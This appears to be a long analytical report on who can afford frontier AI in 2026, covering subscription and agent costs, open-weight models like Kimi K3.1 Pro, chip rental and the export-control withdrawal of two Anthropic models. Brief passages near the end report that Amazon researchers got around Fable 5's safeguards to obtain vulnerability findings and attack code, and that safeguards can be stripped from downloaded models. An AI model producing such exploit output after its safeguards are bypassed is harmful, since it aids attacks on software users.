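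OpenAI charges less for Go in some countries. In India it costs 399 rupees, or about $5, according to CometAPI's *How much is ChatGPT Go?*. The discount doesn't seem to extend to the better models. In Mexico, Go costs 110 pesos and Plus costs 399, or 3.6 times as much, compared with 2.5 times in the United States.

### One price list, four budgets

Comparing these prices with users' budgets requires some assumptions. The World Bank classes a country as low-income if its national income per person is below roughly $1,150 a year, so a student there is assumed to have $95 a month. That student is also assumed to be able to get Go at the Indian price. The other assumed budgets are $1,500 a month in spending for an American student, $5,000 a month in pay for each employee of a small firm, and $50,000 a year for computing at a university lab with five researchers, or $833 a month each.

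For metered use, suppose each person runs one agent session per working day, at the $2.85 calculated earlier for 50 steps with caching on Claude Fable 5.2. The last row shows the list price of what OpenAI's median researcher used in October 2026.

| Monthly purchase per person | Strongest models | Student, low-income country | Student, United States | Small firm | University lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
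| Free plan | Luna | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Go, $5–8 | Luna | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Plus, $20 | GPT-6 Astra, for some tasks | 21% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| Pro, $200 | GPT-6 Pro | 211% | 13% | 4% | 24% |
| 20 agent sessions, $57 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 60% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| OpenAI's median researcher, $48,000 | OpenAI's own models | 505 times | 32 times | 10 times | 58 times |

A firm should find the $200 plan easy to justify, since it pays for itself if it saves an employee more than about an hour and a half a week. For the student in the low-income country, even Go is expensive. The UN's Broadband Commission set a target price for basic internet access of 2 percent of monthly national income per person. Go costs 5 percent of that income, and the student must also pay for the internet connection. Go also excludes API use, so the student can't build an application with it.

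What a subscription buys can also change while its price stays the same. Barlow (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over* that OpenAI corrected a billing mistake in November 2026, after which paying customers could reach their limits up to 40 percent faster. A subscriber who always uses the whole allowance would get up to 29 percent less work done for the same fee.

### $2,400 a day

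OpenAI valued its median researcher's use of agents in October at $2,400 a day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The university lab's annual budget would cover one such researcher for 21 days. OpenAI's researchers ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day on average, and more than two-thirds regularly ran at least four agents at once. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

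This level of use is very new. In late March the median was $14 a day, according to the investor Tomasz Tunguz. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that it was over $600 by mid-August. It then quadrupled in about two months. The figures cover everyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including managers and people who build its computer systems.

This costs OpenAI less than $2,400, because the list price also covers training and profit, while an employee's request only uses chip time. Zach Mink, who writes for The Rundown AI, pointed out that figures based on list prices don't show OpenAI's own costs. If OpenAI spends about a seventh of its revenue on serving customers, as Anthropic does, the computing for $2,400 of tokens would cost it about $350.

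The $350 figure is right if OpenAI has chips to spare. If all its chips are busy, giving an agent to a researcher means turning away a customer, and the cost is the lost revenue, which could be close to the list price. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth that. In a survey of 101 people there, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 percent of their team to keep frontier agents for three months. That answer is striking because the researchers also complained about the agents' poor judgment, though people with nearly free access may value agents differently from people who have to pay.

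A university has to pay the list price even when OpenAI has idle chips, so it may need seven times as much money as OpenAI to do the same work. OpenAI's researchers can also use models before release, which gives them more time to learn how to work with them.

Some companies that don't develop frontier models spend heavily too. In April 2026, an Nvidia vice president said that computing cost his team far more than its employees did (Landymore, 2026, *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents*). Uber's engineers had already used up the company's AI budget for the whole year. So far, heavy use outside the AI laboratories is mostly limited to companies that can afford unexpectedly large bills.

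### Cheaper answers and larger bills

The price of a given level of AI ability falls quickly, while the most demanding users spend more and more. This is why the common claims that AI is getting cheaper and that it is getting more expensive are both true.

Epoch AI found that the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Prices have kept falling since. GPT-5 cost $10 per million output tokens in August 2025, while Kimi K2.6, which scored about as well, cost $4 in May 2026. That is a 60 percent drop in nine months, or about 3.4-fold a year. This is only one pair of models, and the price of input tokens, which matters most for agents, may have fallen less.

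The price of the best model hasn't fallen in the same way. OpenAI's flagship cost a third more per output token in November than in the spring. Use at the frontier has risen much faster than prices. Researchers' use of coding agents at OpenAI, valued at API prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

A user's bill depends on both price and quantity:

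monthly bill = tasks per month × tokens per task × price per token

Someone who asks Claude Fable 5.2 twenty short questions each working day, at about a cent each, pays $4 a month. If prices for the same ability fall 3.4-fold over the next year, the same questions will then cost about $1.20 a month. But if the person also starts giving an agent one task a day, the monthly bill rises to $58. That may be excellent value, since the agent does work they would otherwise do themselves. But someone who has to keep up with competitors who use agents can't just keep asking the same questions and save the difference.

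Falling prices will help the student in the low-income country, but with a delay. If prices keep falling 3.4-fold a year, today's $57 of agent sessions will cost about $5 in two years, the same as Go costs in India now. By then, people at the frontier will probably be using something better. If developers pass lower costs on to customers, almost everyone will eventually be able to afford today's abilities, but the gap at any given time may not shrink. The delay matters little to a student learning algebra, which a two-year-old model can teach perfectly well, but a start-up competing with firms that use the newest model may not survive two years.

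### Rich countries use AI more, and host most of it

A country's AI use is closely related to its income per person. Anthropic measured Claude use in a sample of one million conversations from August 2025, dividing each country's share of use by its share of the working-age population. Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict and the United States 3.6 times, while India's figure was 0.27 and Nigeria's 0.2. Countries with 1 percent more income per person had about 0.7 percent more use. Claude has fewer users than ChatGPT and appeals especially to programmers, so the differences for AI in general may be smaller.

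Microsoft's estimate covers more products but only measures whether people use AI at all. Using data from its own devices, adjusted for market share and internet access, Microsoft calculated that about 25 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14 percent in the Global South. This gap of less than twofold is far smaller than the eighteenfold gap between the United States and Nigeria in Anthropic's data. Part of the difference comes from comparing two large groups of countries instead of two individual countries. The difference would also make sense if people in poorer countries try AI almost as readily as people in richer ones but use it much less.

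Some evidence suggests that the gap in basic access is closing. Chatterji and colleagues, economists at OpenAI and several universities, found that by May 2025 ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. But use can grow quickly in countries that start with few users without catching up in absolute numbers, and the study predates most of the growth in agents.

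AI hardware is more geographically concentrated than its users. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in its data and China had 15 percent, though the data cover only about 10 to 20 percent of the world total. In 2025, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu at the University of Oxford found that nine large cloud companies together offered AI accelerators in just over 30 countries.

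The location of AI data centres matters less to ordinary users than to governments and researchers. A student in Kenya can use a data centre in Virginia because the distance delays a text answer by only a fraction of a second. But a country without AI data centres has to pay for computing in foreign currency, and its access depends on another country's laws.

### What a university lab can rent

At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the lab could rent two H100s for a year with its $50,000, far too few to train a frontier model. It could study or retrain fairly small models on them, but would have to pay other companies for access to the rest of the field's models.

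In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, Marciniak (2026) traces concern about unequal access to computing power back to a 2020 study by Ahmed and Wahed. They examined about 171,000 papers from 57 computer-science conferences and found that large companies and elite universities had increased their share of the research since 2012, partly at the expense of other universities. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 researchers from 35 institutions. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with the computing power they had at three out of five or lower, and only a tenth had access to H100 GPUs.

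That survey was small, and researchers who lacked chips may have been more likely to answer it. But its findings are consistent with data on who owns computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that companies' share of the computing power in its sample rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025.

It is less clear how much harm this does. Plenty of good research needs few chips, and scarcity may encourage universities to look for efficient methods. Marciniak's main concern is independent scrutiny, because a lab that can't reproduce a company's results has to take some of them on trust. More computing power would only partly solve this. Even with a million chips, the lab couldn't inspect a closed model's parameters without the developer's permission, whereas it can examine a downloadable model on much less hardware.

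### What advertising can pay for

OpenAI has said that advertising helps it offer ChatGPT for free or at affordable prices. Medina reported in November that OpenAI was testing ads on the Free and Go plans in some countries, while Plus and Pro had none.

Advertising can fund chat much more easily than agents. Suppose advertisers pay $1 a month to reach one user. At list prices, that would cover almost 100 short exchanges with Claude Fable 5.2 or about 7,700 with Claude Haiku 5.5, but only a third of one agent session on Fable. The proportions would be similar at the developer's own costs. This probably explains why a company can afford to offer unlimited messages with a small model and still charge for anything more demanding.

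Advertisers also pay less to reach people with little money to spend, so ads bring in the least revenue from the users who most need a subsidy. Gulf News' *OpenAI’s cheaper ChatGPT Go plan goes global after India debut* reported that Go had reached 170 countries, which helps people who want more files and images. But regional discounts also have a limit, because they work only while the local price covers the cost of serving the customer, and that cost is about the same for a student in Lagos as for a lawyer in London.

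### Credits and public computers

OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free access to ChatGPT's most advanced models. If each researcher's access is worth $200 a month, the programme is worth $240 million a year at list prices. The programme is generous and reaches far more people than most research grants, but it would give each researcher less than half a percent of what OpenAI's median researcher uses.

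The company that gives the credits can also withdraw them. Marciniak warns that dependence on a few providers may steer researchers towards topics that suit those companies' products and make results harder to reproduce. A researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to study the safety of ChatGPT may hesitate to publish something that would upset the company, even if it never asks for anything in return.

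Public computing would avoid that conflict, but it would be much smaller in scale. In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing power, data and models from public agencies and companies. The task force that designed the full version had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is equivalent to spending a year's worth of the proposed budget about every four days.

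Europe has built larger public machines. JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany that opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each with a GPU similar to an H100. By June 2026, Anthropic was renting more than 13 times as many GPUs from SpaceX. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. All five together would have about half as many chips as Anthropic uses from Amazon alone, although the European chips might be more powerful.

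| Computing power | Chips |
|---|---|
| University lab with $50,000 a year | 2 |
| JUPITER | about 24,000 |
| Anthropic's GPUs from SpaceX, June 2026 | about 325,000 |
| Five proposed European gigafactories | about 500,000 |
| Amazon chips running Claude | over 1 million |

Public machines can be useful without matching a frontier developer's. One percent of JUPITER for a year would give a lab 240 chips, worth almost $6 million at October's rent. That is more than a hundred times what the lab could rent itself. The lab could use them to retrain fairly large models or check many published results. But only 100 labs could have such a share at once, even if climate scientists and physicists used none of the machine. A government therefore has to choose between giving a few labs large shares and giving many labs small ones. Unless the purpose is to build a public frontier model, large shares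 seem better for checking companies' claims, and small ones for training students.

Governments that buy chips during a shortage compete with everyone else for the same supply, so a public order may raise the price for a university outside the programme. This is a reason for governments to order early and for many years, much as the hyperscalers do.

### A billion users, mostly with smaller models

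Google's Gemini app alone passed a billion monthly users in 2026, which is a strong objection to the idea that only a few people have access to AI. Hardly any technology has spread so quickly, and free ChatGPT users now get unlimited answers from a model that would have been remarkable a few years ago.

This is enough for many purposes. Chatterji and colleagues found that practical advice, looking up information and writing made up nearly four-fifths of ChatGPT conversations. Medina advises readers who mostly ask questions and write short texts not to pay. A stronger model would improve some answers, especially about health or law, but most people would probably notice little difference.

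But the billion users don't all have the same models. Google's free users get only Flash-Lite, and OpenAI's get Luna. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, free users could not choose its flagship, Sol, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026).

The difference in how people use AI is larger still. Nearly 98 percent of OpenAI's employees use Codex, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots*. At other organisations, only about 17 percent of active ChatGPT and Codex users used Codex, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Yet in June 2026 Codex generated 64 percent of the output tokens that OpenAI's business customers received from the two products. If the 17 and 64 percent figures described the same people, Codex users would on average get about ten times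 as much output from Codex as the average user gets from ChatGPT.

OpenAI also reports that the gap between its heaviest business users and the rest is widening. An agent can write a lot of bad code, so more output doesn't always mean more useful work, and many firms may have little for an agent to do. But free chat is little help to a firm that would benefit from agents and can't pay for them.

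## Kimi and other downloadable models as a way around the large providers

A firm that can't pay for agents on Claude Fable 5.2 can use an open-weight model instead. The strongest at the end of 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which released it to API customers on October 23 and published the weights on November 4. It costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that this is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and it is a quarter of the price of Fable 5.2. The Paris company Mistral released its Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web, and Amazon released the weights of its model, Ergo, on December 1.

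### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It counts from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By December 3, 29 days after publication, the lag had grown to 93 days because a downloaded model does not improve by itself. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading model, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

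Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities between January and May 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the cybersecurity gap in October at six to seven months, based on comparing GLM-5.3, by the Chinese developer Z.ai, with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that the gap was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

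| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general index, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |
| Raschka, general index, December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days (175 at release) |
| Epoch AI, general index, January to May | best available at the time | 4 months on average |
| AISI, cybersecurity, July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, cybersecurity, October | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

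Part of the difference between three months and seven arises because Barry's comparison came out before Kimi K3.1 Pro did. The UK institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, in tests on three simulated computer networks. That puts Kimi about five months behind in cybersecurity when its weights came out.

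The remaining difference probably reflects what developers train their models to do. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it released the weights. Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months in a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, where no developer had a safety reason to limit its model's abilities.

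A single index can also suggest a trend that other tests don't show. In June 2026, Dborin (*Prediction*, 2026) extrapolated the shrinking gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on December 3. Dborin doubted this and repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag was just under five months and had hardly changed. Raschka's figure of 93 days is also for December 3.

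Developers' own tests give the most favorable results. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that the earlier Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published for it, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. All these measures also leave out models that the closed developers have built but not released.

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that open and closed models are both good enough for work that would take a person less than about eight hours. On tasks of 8 to 12 hours, open models were about four months behind.

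### Renting enough chips for a trillion parameters

The chips that run a model have to keep all its parameters in memory. Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves space but makes it less precise. Many large models can run well with four bits per parameter, or half a byte:

gigabytes for the weights = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

At four bits each, a trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven can hold the weights, but customers usually rent servers with eight. The spare memory is useful for the KV cache, which stores data computed from each user's text.

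Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). It uses only about 104 billion of them for each token. This reduces the amount of calculation but not the memory, because the next token may need different ones. At October's rent of $2.74 per H100, the costs are:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | H100s, in servers of eight | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
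|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 8 | $22 | $192,000 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 550 GB | 8 | $22 | $192,000 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 24 | $66 | $576,000 |

The university lab with $50,000 a year could not keep any of these models running on its two H100s, but it could rent 24 of them for a week for about $11,000 to examine Kimi's inner workings.

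Smaller models need far less computing power. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from a year earlier or less. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone, without a signal or a data centre.

### When a private copy saves money

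Running Kimi K3.1 Pro privately is cheaper than buying its tokens only for a customer who uses it a lot. The medium request from Emberson and Sevilla's estimate, typical of coding agents, has 25,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Moonshot charges five cents for the input and one cent for the output, so the break-even point is:

requests per hour = rent per hour / price per request = $65.76 / $0.06 ≈ 1,100

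The 24 chips could handle that. If they reach 40 percent of their rated speed, they read each request in about half a second, or ten minutes for all 1,100. The rest of the hour is enough to write the answers if the servers work on about 20 at once.

If each agent sends one request a minute, 18 agents working day and night would justify the rent. If they work only 40 hours a week, the firm still pays for all 168 hours and needs 4.2 times as many agents to justify it. Caching also makes buying tokens more attractive. If 23,000 of the 25,000 input tokens come from a cache at a tenth of the normal price, a request costs 1.9 cents instead of six.

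| Agents work | Price per request | Break-even requests per hour | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night | 6 cents | 1,100 | 18 |
| 40 hours a week | 6 cents | 4,600 | 77 |
| Day and night, with caching | 1.9 cents | 3,500 | 59 |
| 40 hours a week, with caching | 1.9 cents | 14,800 | about 250 |

Hiring an engineer at $200,000 a year to maintain the servers would raise all these figures by about a third. The last row is already close to the most that 24 H100s could handle, so a firm that operates only during office hours might never save money by running Kimi itself.

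A firm that is satisfied with Kimi can buy Kimi tokens without renting any chips, so the price of those tokens is the right comparison for the cost of self-hosting. Comparing with Fable 5.2's prices instead makes self-hosting look about four times better. For most firms, privacy and control are better reasons than cost to run a private copy.

### Many sellers of the same model

A company that sells Kimi to many customers can keep its chips busy all day. By the same calculation, 24 H100s could process up to about 6,600 requests an hour for one cent each. Moonshot charges six cents per request without caching. Other hosts could charge less than that, even after paying for staff and idle hours, and they can all download the same model. Claude customers can choose between Anthropic and a few large clouds, but Anthropic has a say in all those sales.

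Independent hosts already sell access to open-weight models. Epoch AI's list of tested models includes Kimi K2.5 on Fireworks and GLM-4.7 on Together. Both hosts are American, so customers can use these Chinese models without sending data to China. Switching models can also be easy. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, Dubach kept Anthropic's coding tool and changed only the model, using OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different hosts. Kimi felt very slow at first.

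Hosts of the same model can differ in speed. Moonshot sells a version of K3.1 Pro that is two to three times as fast for twice the price. A host can also cut costs by storing the weights less precisely, which customers may not notice until the answers get worse. Moonshot offers a "Vendor Verifier" on its Kimi website for checking other companies' versions of its models.

Open-weight models are usually much cheaper than closed ones. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open models cost a fifth of closed ones* (2026), an automated analysis of 358 models on OpenRouter, found that the median price of closed models was 5.6 times that of open ones. This is weak evidence of how much competition lowers prices, because the two groups differ in ability as well as in who may sell them.

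The discount is smaller among the best models. In September, Mozilla found that the leading open model cost 60 percent as much as the leading closed one. A low price per token also saves less if the model needs more tokens. In tests by Artificial Analysis, Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol $1.04, according to Willison (2026). Ergo may offer a larger saving on easier work. The Rundown AI reported in December that it passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent. Each task Ergo passed therefore cost about an eighth as much.

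Competition among hosts can remove a host's excess profit, but not the premium it pays for scarce chips. Akimitsu cites Widder and colleagues, who argued in a 2024 study that talk of "open" models obscures how concentrated the computing behind them is. Huawei has adapted its software to run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own chips, which gives users a partial alternative to Nvidia, but few buyers outside China can use those chips.

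### What users keep, and what they still need

Once someone has downloaded Kimi, Moonshot can't take back the copy, raise its price or lower its usage limits. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone, and a company that has built a product on it can keep the same version for years. Moonshot can still attach conditions to the licence. Epoch AI lists Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted but Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted.

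The same permanence makes open-weight models harder to control. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded against six versions, for about $1,000 each.

Downloading a model does not give anyone the next version. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the further training that teaches a finished model to do particular kinds of work. Someone who downloaded K3 in July could have tried to improve it, but would have needed Moonshot's training tasks and a lot of chips to match K3.1 Pro. Outsiders also cannot repeat the original training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none included a full account of the training data. A public consortium in Switzerland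 has shown that full openness is possible by releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model it trained on public supercomputers.

### Who pays for free models

Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access, and its free model downloads advertise both. The company is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to a link in *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). New shareholders may ask why it gives its best model to hosting companies that compete with it.

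Amazon has a more secure reason to publish Ergo. Customers who download the model need chips to run it, and many will rent them from Amazon. So Ergo may free customers from Anthropic or OpenAI while leaving them no less dependent on a hyperscaler.

Developers have changed their minds before about offering models for download. Meta released Llama 3.1 for download in 2024, when it was only 71 days behind the frontier by Raschka's method, yet in April 2026 it offered its new Muse Spark only as a service. But by October, *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) listed Muse among the open-weight families. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but Epoch AI lists the large Qwen3-Max as available only through an API.

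Security worries have already delayed one release. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work. After a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models had started to materialise. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer but decided against it.

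Companies will probably keep releasing downloadable models, because several in different countries benefit from doing so, and if one stops, another can attract its users. But they may delay their strongest models or release them without some of their abilities.

### Training without one giant data centre

Moonshot has stayed close to the frontier with "far, far fewer resources" than Anthropic and OpenAI, in the words of Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. Epoch AI's estimates support this for an earlier model. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's general index and used 5.8 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150 and used about 11 times as many, though its operation count is speculative. A developer that follows the leaders can copy methods the leaders had to discover.

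Even so, training K2.5 would take about four million H100-hours if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. At October's rental prices, that would cost $11 million, or 220 years of the university lab's budget, not counting failed experiments.

Some start-ups hope to avoid needing a large data centre by combining chips from many owners over the internet. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training and distinguish it from distributed training, in which one company links several of its own sites. Both usually involve training several copies of a model at once, each on different data, and periodically combining what the copies have learned. Newer algorithms cut the communication this requires by a factor of up to about 500, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough for small models.

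By July 2025, the start-ups Prime Intellect and Nous Research had each trained models of about 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. Prime Intellect combined the copies of its model, INTELLECT-1, only once every 38 minutes. These models performed worse than others of the same size, but their makers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Kryś and colleagues estimated that the leading start-ups in the field had raised $145 million in total, about as much as Anthropic spent on computing every 32 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

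Kimi K3.1 Pro has 280 times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. At one byte per parameter over a connection of one gigabit a second, a site can send INTELLECT-1's 10 billion parameters in 80 seconds, but sending Kimi's takes more than six hours. Each site also has to hold a complete copy of the model, and a model of Kimi's size needs far more memory than a home computer has. Training needs several times as much memory as running the model. Splitting one copy across several sites would solve the memory problem, but the chips would then have to communicate much more often. Kryś and colleagues describe it as an open question whether communication could be similarly reduced in that case.

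They expect the hyperscalers to keep their lead even if decentralised training improves. The new algorithms let developers use scattered chips but don't reduce the number they need, and a hyperscaler can adopt any method that works. OpenAI and Google have already trained frontier models across several data centres, which helps when no single place has enough electricity. Volunteers can provide a lot of hardware, but it has much less computing power than you would expect from the number of machines. At its peak, the Folding@home project, which simulates proteins on people's own computers, had 280,000 GPUs. Their combined speed of about 10¹⁸ operations a second was roughly that of a thousand H100s, although the two speeds are for different kinds of arithmetic.

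Post-training is better suited to scattered chips than pre-training is, because much of the work is having the model attempt tasks, which each site can do separately. A group without a large data centre would therefore do best to start from a model that a company with one has already trained, such as Kimi.

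## The forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

Customers can suddenly lose access to a closed model even if they are willing to pay for it, while anyone who has downloaded Kimi can keep their copy. On June 12, 2026, the US government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its two most advanced models at the time. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

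Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in October by the legal site Lawfare, describes the result as a licensing system in practice. Under such a system, a developer needs government approval before releasing a model. The Trump administration maintains that its reviews are voluntary.

### From voluntary review to an order

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government. The public may have to wait longer. The section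 on these models cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, but it does not limit the government's powers under other laws.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for cyber defence. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer.

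| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | general public | selected partners | not released |
| June 12–26 | no customers | no customers | not released |
| June 26–30 | no customers | approved US organisations | small group of partners |
| July 1 | general public | approved US organisations, others under discussion | small group of partners |

On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI announced its limited release of GPT-5.6 in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) and told the government which partners were taking part. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on June 30. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to Axios reporting quoted in Conner's earlier article for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration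 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### Who lost access

Lutnick's order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said Fable was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The model had been out for only three days, so this was probably the number who could use it rather than the number who had. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

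The withdrawal may have affected some companies that had not chosen Fable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that software that automatically switches to a developer's newest model could stop working. It also advised American companies to check which employees were foreign nationals, because those employees might remain locked out if Anthropic restored access only for Americans. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government on June 23 over the harm to its business.

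Fable 5 came back on slightly different terms after the government permitted its return. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that a new safety filter would block more harmless coding requests. Until July 7, a week after the model returned, subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it. After that, they had to pay extra for credits to use it.

### Whether using a model is an export

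Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without a public rule. The Commerce Department had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 law allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence if an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick gave this risk as his reason, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But the order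 also applied to a Canadian lawyer with no connection to either country.

The main legal dispute is whether sending questions to a model counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This rule would cover Fable only if letting someone use the model meant giving them its technology, but users receive only answers, not the model's parameters. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

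The government could reply that access does give away some of the technology, because a rival can train its own model on Fable's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rule on foreign nationals inside the United States exempts the compiled version of a program, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the original code.

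*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests a more plausible argument, that a working cyberattack written by the model might itself be controlled technology. This would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block those answers.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, before any court had settled the question. Anthropic had chosen to negotiate instead of suing.

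### What was wrong with Fable

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

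Anthropic argued that the technique gave users nothing new. In its tests, less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same attack code. If those results are right, withdrawing Fable did not keep that attack from Chinese intelligence.

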